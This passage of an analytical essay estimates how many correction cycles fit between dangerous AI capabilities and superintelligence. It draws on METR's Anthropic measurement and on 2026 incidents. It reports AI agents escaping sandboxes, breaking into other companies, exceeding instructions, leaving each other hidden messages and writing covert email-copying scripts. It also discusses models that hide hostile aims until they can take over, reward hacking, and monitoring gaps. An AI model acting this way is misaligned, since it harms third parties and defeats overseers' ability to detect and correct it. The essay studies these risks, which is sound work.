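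Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that ordinary jobs may eventually account for most of AI's value, but reply that research automation could still bring enormous capabilities in a short time. The interval depends on how dangerous AI is, not on its economic value. But their reply does not settle whether *r* is above 1, and on that question the new model is closer to Epoch's view than the earlier one.

None of these models is very reliable for the period after full automation. Davidson and Epoch both say that their models do not predict it well, and Kokotajlo calls it very poorly understood.

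### Amdahl's law and the shortage of experiments

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI cannot help with 10% of a researcher's work, the work as a whole can speed up by at most a factor of ten, even if everything else becomes instant. A ceiling of ten would put the interval between those in the table above for ceilings of 5 and 25, at roughly a decade.

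Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the law applies to the speed of existing tasks, but AI could also change which tasks people do. Suppose running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI couldn't help with that, but AI was far better at choosing which experiments to run. If the new experiments were three times as informative, research could still go more than twice as fast. Some of the slow tasks might also disappear, for example if artificially generated data replaced data from people.

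The reply is sound, but it makes the forecast depend on taste again. A company whose AI coded brilliantly but chose experiments no better than its staff would hit the limit, so the interval would depend on how much better than the best humans an AI could become at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a great deal of room for improvement. In their survey, which received eight answers, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated that a company made up only of its best researchers would progress about six times faster than one made up of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that such a range is unlikely to end exactly at the best humans. This is a plausible argument for some improvement beyond human level, but it does little to show whether the gain would be threefold or a thousandfold.

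A related objection is that a shortage of computers would limit the speedup, because faster researchers can't hurry an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week. In the poll on computing power, the typical researcher expected to keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut this to 40%, because the respondents' work needed less computing power than research at the leading companies. From that figure they estimate that making researchers thirty times faster, with the same computers, would speed up progress only about sevenfold. Their forecast therefore already includes a severe shortage. Critics who think the shortage is worse have to say how much worse, and both sides have only small polls as evidence.

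### What METR found inside Anthropic

Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence about feedback came from companies' descriptions of themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside measurement. METR's researchers worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, with access to data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees.

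METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates overall that the pace has doubled on well-defined tasks, though it would not be surprised by a multiple anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

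METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, so the 80% applies to the present rather than to the whole year.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth, and therefore the acceleration, look larger than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to tests than its competitors' are. The pace before October 2025, which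 METR used as the baseline, may also have been unusually slow.

Staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. Even accurate answers would not mean that research was 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on a little under two thirds of the work, with none on the rest, would make the whole 2.4 times as fast.

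The measurement also implies a research multiplier of about 2.4. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made overall progress about 1.7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that roughly half of AI progress comes from software, the part that AI researchers speed up, and the other half from computing power. On that estimate, software progress must have been 2.4 times faster to make overall progress 1.7 times faster. In *AI 2027* the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

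METR's uncertainty is large on this scale. By the same steps, its lower figure of 1.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.5, which would put Anthropic most of a year behind the scenario. Its upper figure of 3 gives a multiplier of about 4, close to that of a superhuman coder. The report is strong evidence that some feedback has begun, but it cannot show where Anthropic stands in the takeoff calculation.

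The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says many of its conclusions match his own. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's permission to work there. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. A company preparing to sell shares might also welcome a finding that it is progressing quickly, although Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace during the same months.

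METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Humans still direct the research, and employees told METR that AI mostly works as an assistant. No AI company has yet run its research without people, which is the experiment that would test the models.

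AI may already have crossed one company's early-warning threshold for research automation. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed a low catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is low but finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. If they had, then by the developers' own thresholds, research automation arrived about five months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. This interval is a loose measure because the two companies set their thresholds separately, but it is much shorter than the gaps that surveys of researchers imply.

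Other companies describe similar effects without publishing measurements, and their executives have an interest in making such claims to investors. According to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of the company's models, and that he expected more of this within a year.

### Forecasts after the METR report

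The report surprised the people who had modelled the feedback most carefully. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would have stretched the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

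Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore moved their forecasts much earlier. They calculate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only an even chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. In their model, a superhuman researcher must also be able to automate coding, so the forecast implies an automated coder by 2027, earlier than either of the medians they gave in April.

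They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

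The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from keeping only the simulations that happened to match one surprising number, and requiring them also to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May makes the forecast slower. The other methods leave out any further acceleration, so their dates could be too late, but most of them extend a trend that has lasted about a year, mostly at one company, and that METR measured with wide uncertainty. The agreement among the four methods is much less reassuring because they depend on the same few measurements.

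If METR's figure were 1.4 instead of 1.9, AI's share of the gain would be a factor of about 1.3, and the group's earlier model would need far less correction. The forecast is therefore unusually sensitive to one estimate. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

Other readers of the report drew weaker conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the report should not have surprised anyone, because the companies had been saying much the same for months. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks people may be overreacting. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone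 slowed development.

Christiano has moved much further. He earlier estimated that AI would take years to transform the world, with a real chance of months. Mother Jones reports that in November he told an audience there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or overthrow the government. He is an OpenAI board member but was speaking in a personal capacity. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine describes such short timelines as outliers even among the people most worried about AI, most of whom expect the gravest risks to be a few years away.

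Forecasters now disagree mainly about how much to trust that one year of acceleration will continue. If it does, they expect TED-AI about two years after the first High-rated hacking model. Those who think the acceleration will fade as experiments run short can accept every number METR published and still expect several more years. The AI Futures Model's median ratio of 1.2 suggests such a fade for gains from taste alone.

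## How many correction chances fit into the interval

A correction chance is one correction cycle, from noticing a failure to checking the repair, that people can finish before the full combination arrives. The simplest count is:

Correction chances = length of the interval ÷ length of one correction cycle, rounded down

The count includes only complete cycles because a half-finished correction may protect nobody. It also assumes that cycles follow each other without a break, that every cycle succeeds, and that each is as useful as the last. Events in 2026 provide real cycle lengths and show that these assumptions are far from true.

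### Forty-eight days at OpenAI

The best-documented correction cycle is OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and the last comes from its September announcement about Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get round its block on internet access and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices around this time |
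| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise against stopping the evaluation |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and repairs it |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |
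| 25 July | OpenAI stops all work on the model mainly responsible |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run |

The break-in began 48 days before the restart. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public. It took the other 39 to shut the models down, rebuild its research systems and set stricter conditions for training. The restart is a reasonable end point because by then the company had judged its repairs good enough for its largest planned run, though it was still holding back some smaller ones.

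The starting point is more debatable. If the cycle began with the first failed attempt on 8 May, it lasted 112 days. The internal team noticed forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. In early July the leaders handling incidents still did not know that agents had been using an internal service to leave each other messages. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

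Some correction cycles start with failures during a developer's internal use, rather than with an attack on an outsider. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few OpenAI employees a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

### Two years or more for a law

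Governments usually work more slowly than companies. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Those two years understate the length of the legislative cycle, because the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021 and could only start to check whether enforcement worked after August 2026.

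Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

A government can move faster when it already has the legal powers it needs. It can also prepare a law whose requirements apply automatically whenever a company finishes a sufficiently capable model. The slow legislative work would then happen before the failure, and the response afterwards might take weeks.

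### The count for 13 months and for 32.6 months

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about 396 days, enough for eight company cycles of 48 days but no legislative cycle. The autumn 2025 Metaculus median of 32.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligence is about 992 days, enough for 20 company cycles and one legislative cycle. The October 2026 reading of 28.1 months would allow 17 company cycles and one legislative cycle.

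Both forecasts start after the first dangerous capability, so their counts leave out earlier chances. The interval is about four years for a forecaster who starts in February 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking, and expects superintelligence in 2030. That is enough time for about 30 company cycles and two legislative ones, and OpenAI has already used a few of the company cycles.

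The count for a company depends heavily on which dates mark the start and end of its cycle. The table also uses a later end date, 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after a second escape.

| Cycle | Length | Chances in 13 months | Chances in 32.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to first restart | 48 days | 8 | 20 |
| Break-in to second restart | 82 days | 4 | 12 |
| First failed attempt to first restart | 112 days | 3 | 8 |
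| First failed attempt to second restart | 146 days | 2 | 6 |

The longer cycles measure how long it took to deal with the problem, while the shortest measures only the response time once the damage had begun. The shortest would be the better guide for a company that learns to act on early signals, but OpenAI did not act on them in 2026.

### Repairs that did not hold

OpenAI repaired the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had used a different weakness to get back on the internet. The next escape came 23 days after the August restart, on 20 September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident, but its kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

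The second response was much quicker. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. At that pace, 13 months would allow 36 cycles. But the incident was smaller, and the company had spent the summer building the monitoring and controls it needed to respond.

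OpenAI also tested the September repair more thoroughly before relying on it. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before restarting training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now train on stored copies of web pages, because OpenAI considers it irresponsible to give them live access for now. Removing live access is probably a sturdier repair than blocking one way of misusing it, though it does not make the models behave better.

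The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

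A repair can also cause a new failure. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that an AI reads. If so, fixing one weakness created another that needed its own correction cycle.

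Two of OpenAI's three repairs therefore failed within weeks, and it is too early to judge the third. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how much the number of lasting corrections depends on it. If one repair in three held, the eight chances in 13 months would yield two or three lasting corrections, and the 20 chances in 32.6 months would yield six or seven.

### Failures that nobody notices

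A correction cycle cannot begin until somebody notices the failure. In 2026 the longest delay was often the time before anyone outside the company knew. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at four companies. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Google had published the case in May, OpenAI would have had a public warning two months before its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

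OpenAI was also late to disclose its agents' behaviour on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company revealed in late September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal sites during the summer. In one case they took already public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The company was reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised behaviour by its agents.

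These cases came to light because the agents left searchable records. Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that their models had broken into three organisations. A system that deliberately hid its actions would be harder to catch, and the weakness METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring shows that such hiding was possible. A longer interval adds no chances to fix a failure that nobody ever notices.

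When several companies fail in the same way at about the same time, people get fewer chances to correct the problem than the number of incidents suggests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had a model break into another company's systems. If each company had learned immediately from the others' incidents, the four would have provided several correction cycles. Because the companies disclosed the incidents late, they mostly learned the same lesson separately.

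### When each cycle covers more ground

Once AI systems do most of the research, each 48-day cycle covers more progress than the one before. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff calculation, the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about ten months with median inputs. The table divides those months into cycles and gives the progress in each as the number of years human researchers would need to make it.

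| Time after the superhuman coder | Progress, in years of human research |
|---|---|
| First 48 days | 0.8 |
| Second 48 days | 1.1 |
| Third 48 days | 2 |
| Fourth 48 days | 4 |
| Fifth 48 days | 9 |
| Sixth 48 days | 39 |
| Last 24 days | 62 |

The last two steps of the calculation, from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, take less than six months, which is enough time for three complete cycles. More than half of the progress comes in the last 24 days, which is too short for even one cycle. If a team began a repair at the start of the sixth cycle and finished it at the end, the system it fixed would be the equivalent of 39 years of human research behind the newest one.

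For each cycle to take up no more than 0.8 years of progress, as the first did, the company would have to finish a cycle in a little over three hours by the end. Some stages can become that short. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But those stages cover only noticing and stopping, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI needed 39 days for everything that followed.

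AI systems might speed up the repairs as well. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with the systems they guard. This would help more with software flaws, where a test can show whether a patch works, than with a model's aims, where success is harder to check.

The acceleration in the table depends on multipliers that may be far too high. If the research multiplier stopped rising at 25, each 48-day cycle would cover at most 3.3 years of human research, and the whole takeoff would include nearly 38 cycles. A ceiling would therefore improve people's chances, because there would be more cycles and each would cover less change.

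### What pauses add

Companies can also lengthen the interval deliberately. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and paused its largest run for longer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some training after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet. OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, and the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

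Anthropic then announced a delay that did not follow an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's essay of 30 November as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in building a new model, from November to January, at least six weeks later. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

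Comparing these periods with the two OpenAI cycles shows how much correction each has room for.

| Measure | Length | 48-day cycles | 11-day cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period for each new model | 14 days | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 42 days | 0 | 3 |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | 1 | 5 to 8 |

A 14-day wait leaves time for a repair like the one in September, when the team already had its tools in place. Waiting 60 days also leaves time for a repair like the summer's, which followed a failure nobody had prepared for.

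The waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. In *AI 2027* three models, Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5, appear in the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A 60-day wait after each would lengthen that interval by as much as six months, and a 90-day wait by as much as nine. The real gain would be smaller, because the company could keep doing research with its older models. Anthropic's exemption for safety, security and alignment work is sensible because it lets repairs continue while the new model isn't used to make its successors more capable.

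A training pause does not necessarily slow research. OpenAI restored some work under stricter controls during the summer. By mid-August, while its largest training run was still paused, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at customer prices.

Slowing all research does more than a single pause, because it also reduces how much progress each cycle covers. If every multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation were half as large, the ten-month takeoff would last 20 months and hold 13 cycles instead of six, each covering half as much progress on average. Safeguards cause a mild slowdown of this kind. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. If that overhead slowed all of a company's research in proportion, 13 months would become about 15 and a half, with room for one more cycle.

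### Rivals who keep going

The main objection to pausing is that the interval ends when the first developer anywhere reaches the full combination, so a company that pauses alone can delay that date by at most its lead over its competitors. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

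A company with a three-month lead that paused alone could add one 48-day cycle before a rival caught up. If all the American companies paused together, they could add three to seven cycles before Chinese developers caught up, though in both cases the lead could be used only once.

More than 1,100 people, including Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter arguing for coordination on the grounds that, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief summarises it, competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI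 first.

The 2026 pauses count against the strongest version of the objection, since two leading rivals both accepted delays of weeks without a treaty or a law. They do not show that companies would accept delays of months, and outsiders cannot easily check what happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing new products during the same months.

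A rule that applied to every company would deal with part of this problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level, and suggests that it may be best to start with domestic regulation. On Amodei's figures, American rules alone could gain at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. The ten extra years in *AI 2040* would increase the number of company cycles from about 30 to more than 100, and of legislative cycles from two to seven. Gaining those years requires the Chinese government to slow down as well.

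## Whether early corrections carry over to the critical systems

Counting correction chances treats a repair to a weak system as though it also protected people from a strong one. The argument that a long interval makes a catastrophe less likely depends on this, and on three other things. It has four premises:

1. People can survive the failures that happen before the full combination arrives.
2. People notice those failures.
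3. The lessons apply to later, more dangerous systems.
4. People act on the lessons in time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about whether the lessons carry over. They are both gloomy about whether people would act.

### Surviving the early failures

The first premise is true almost by definition, since people can recover from anything an AI does by itself before the full combination arrives. But nobody will know when it arrives. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith notes that people may not recognise the first occasion on which an AI could have taken over. Researchers might therefore run a test as a rehearsal when a failure would already be unrecoverable. Getting through that first occasion would not end the danger, because someone could then build a stronger AI that also has to be safe.

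Carlsmith also warns against reading too much into the phrase "first critical try". Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a first critical try at not being poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also get some hard things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, after practising in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The dispute is therefore about whether weak AI systems are similar enough to dangerous ones for the practice to carry over.

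### Noticing failures after each repair

Companies could reconstruct the failures of 2026 because the agents had left records, but repairs may make later failures harder to reconstruct. In "AGI Ruin", published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad reasoning partly improves its reasoning and partly teaches it bad reasoning that the detector misses.

A commenter on Barak's post describes a cycle that a company could repeat with every model. The company sees a fault but does too little to understand the cause. When the fault starts to hurt its products, it applies a patch that makes the fault rarer. The model is now usable, the remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect, and the company moves on to a larger model. A longer interval would then only add more rounds of this cycle.

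A company could break this pattern by keeping some detectors out of training as an independent check, but independence is hard to achieve. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the popular strategy of combining several imperfect protections so that one still works when another fails. They point out that its success depends on how much the protections' failure conditions overlap. For example, three monitors that all rely on a model writing down its plans would all fail if it stopped doing so.

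### Yudkowsky's case that lessons break at the crossing

Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot let a system try lethal actions and correct it afterwards, so they have to train it where its failures are harmless. The good behaviour it learns there must hold in conditions it has never met. He also argues that a more intelligent system has new options and probably new ways of reasoning, so new problems may appear and problems that an earlier patch suppressed may return.

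Some problems might appear only when the danger is real. An AI cannot seriously consider whether to overpower its creators until it could succeed. Researchers can simulate that choice for a weaker system, but Yudkowsky expects the resulting fixes to be local patches that a superintelligence would break.

He also roughly estimates how many alignment problems would arrive late. One alignment problem is that a system might deliberately look better behaved than it is. If this problem first appears at a typical time, about half of the others would show up only after it.

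Several safeguards might also fail at once. Yudkowsky compares AI training with natural selection, which in effect trained humans to leave as many descendants as possible. People abandoned that aim long after they invented farming, when contraception and many other technologies arrived in a short burst.

Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce future problems early to study them. This would help only if they predicted every dangerous problem, reproduced it in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. He suspects this would be very difficult.

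*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, develops the same argument. They imagine testing a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, when they have a well-tested theory of how the machine works, but they think AI researchers have no such theory.

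A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Of the three, that one matters most for estimating the value of the interval.

### Christiano's case for continuity

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, standards they cannot yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings, and unanswered theoretical questions.

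He also doubts that there would be a great leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones, because developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased. He prefers to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly throughout the present range of human behaviour, and perhaps far beyond it.

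Christiano replies to the estimate about late problems that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the problems behind it become visible once they have solved it. If they fail to solve it, he argues, they die whether or not there were other problems. This is a good reply about the odds of success, but it makes time more important, because people would have to fix deception before starting on the rest. A short interval might allow enough cycles to fix deception but none for the other problems.

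Christiano makes his wider case for continuity in "Takeoff speeds" (2018), an essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. The essay defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly as large an effect as AGI itself, so the world should already be changing radically by the time a system can take over. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern in the history of technology.

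Yudkowsky's reply uses that exception. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that very nearly could, and it did almost nothing. The example supports his claim that effects can change quickly, but it helps him less on whether people can learn beforehand. Enrico Fermi's team had used measurements on smaller piles to predict when theirs would become critical, which was possible because they had a good theory of chain reactions. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI lacks such a theory.

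The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky over takeoff is not yet settled, because the economy has not doubled within a four-year period, let alone within one year. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that both could be partly right if AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence. In that case, researchers who hoped to stop at a system that can do research, and use it to improve their defences, might find it hard to stop.

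Continuity may also matter less than Christiano's side hopes. A reply to Barak describes the gap as one between failures people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Even if progress across that gap is smooth, lessons still have to carry from one side to the other. Barak answers that there are many intermediate points, and that lessons only have to carry from each system to the next.

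### A system that behaves well only while it is weak

The hardest case for Barak and Christiano is an AI with hostile aims that hides them until it can win. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak calls this possible but highly unlikely, because each generation of the system would have to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Many copies would also be running at several companies, and if some misjudged the moment to act, people would catch them.

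A clumsy deceiver would probably be caught, because companies run so many tasks. If a system gave itself away once in a million tasks on average, and a company ran ten million tasks, the chance of seeing no slip would be about one in 22,000. But a system might have nothing to give away, because it could decide briefly, or without any recorded reasoning, that rebellion was not worth considering yet, and then do honest work.

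Another commenter on Barak's post describes the problem using two levels of capability: a lower one at which a hostile AI can reliably hide its aims, and a higher one at which it can take over. Researchers can study such systems only below the lower level, where the deception is poor and may work differently than in more capable systems. Just below that level, they would miss many cases and could not tell whether a training method had removed the hostile aims or made the AI better at hiding them.

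The useful part of the interval for correcting this flaw ends when systems learn to hide it. If the interval lasts 32.6 months but systems can reliably hide the flaw after 12, a correction cycle of 112 days, the time from OpenAI's first failed escape attempt to its first restart, would fit three times into the useful period, compared with eight times into the full interval.

Another commenter considers whether researchers could trick the AI into acting early. In the example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once it estimates that chance at 23%. Researchers make it overestimate its chance by five points, so it acts on day 18 and reveals itself. They have then run an 18% risk of losing control, and they do not know whether the next version will act at the same threshold. If the AI waited for 99%, the same trick would expose it only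 when its real chance was 94%. Slower progress would give researchers more days for such tests, but it would not make a test near the threshold safer.

Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the central difficulty. Once people rely on an AI to reject a chance to take control, they cannot safely test directly whether it will.

### A flaw that looks the same at every scale

The opposite case is a model that ignores limits to finish its task. A weak model with this flaw might delete a test it cannot pass. A stronger one might break into another company's computers, as agents did in 2026 after testers told them to hack something else. A very powerful one might seize whatever resources the task seemed to need. People can see the flaw early, measure it and check whether a repair has reduced it.

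Barak's picture fits this case well, since the failures would grow before any was fatal. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to the repair, because a patch that works on one model may fail on a larger one. Commenters on Barak's post give the example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Models often look well behaved under light training and start to exploit the score when developers train them harder.

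Barak replies that people would see the deterioration as it happened. He is probably right about this kind of flaw if each new model is only moderately stronger than the last. But late in the takeoff that Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate, a single 48-day cycle covers decades' worth of human research, so the next model would be more than moderately stronger.

### Which fixes have lasted

Nobody has tried a correction on an AI system that could take over. The available evidence is about whether corrections carry over from one generation of weaker models to the next, and it is mixed.

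The most encouraging sign is that good behaviour has spread beyond the situations in which developers trained it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment count each alarming incident as evidence but ignore how few there are, when both should count. He compares AI motives with image classifiers, which can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. He also notes that misbehaving models have mostly had goals that people can understand, such as completing a task or being helpful. He had not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange long-term goal of its own. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this.

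Carlsmith qualifies the claim. An AI that follows instructions safely can have somewhat strange motives, because it only has to refuse dangerous options when they come up, but an AI that people trusted to run the future would need motives that were almost exactly right. Even safe instruction-following has to work on the first safety-critical try, and he concedes that his argument gives no extra reassurance about models that fake good behaviour.

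OpenAI's short-lived repairs of 2026 give less reason for confidence. After one route to the internet was blocked, the agents still tended to look for another. But most of these repairs changed the computers around the models rather than the models themselves, so their failure is little evidence about whether changes to a model's behaviour last.

OpenAI's simulation of the July break-in is closer to such a test. Astra behaved better in it than its less capable predecessor, so bad behaviour does not have to increase with capability. But this is only one task, and a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. Barak, who works at OpenAI, agrees that models' awareness of their situation is among the harder things to study, along with scheming. He and his colleagues have observed some tendency in models to pursue hidden goals, which at least gives researchers something to study.

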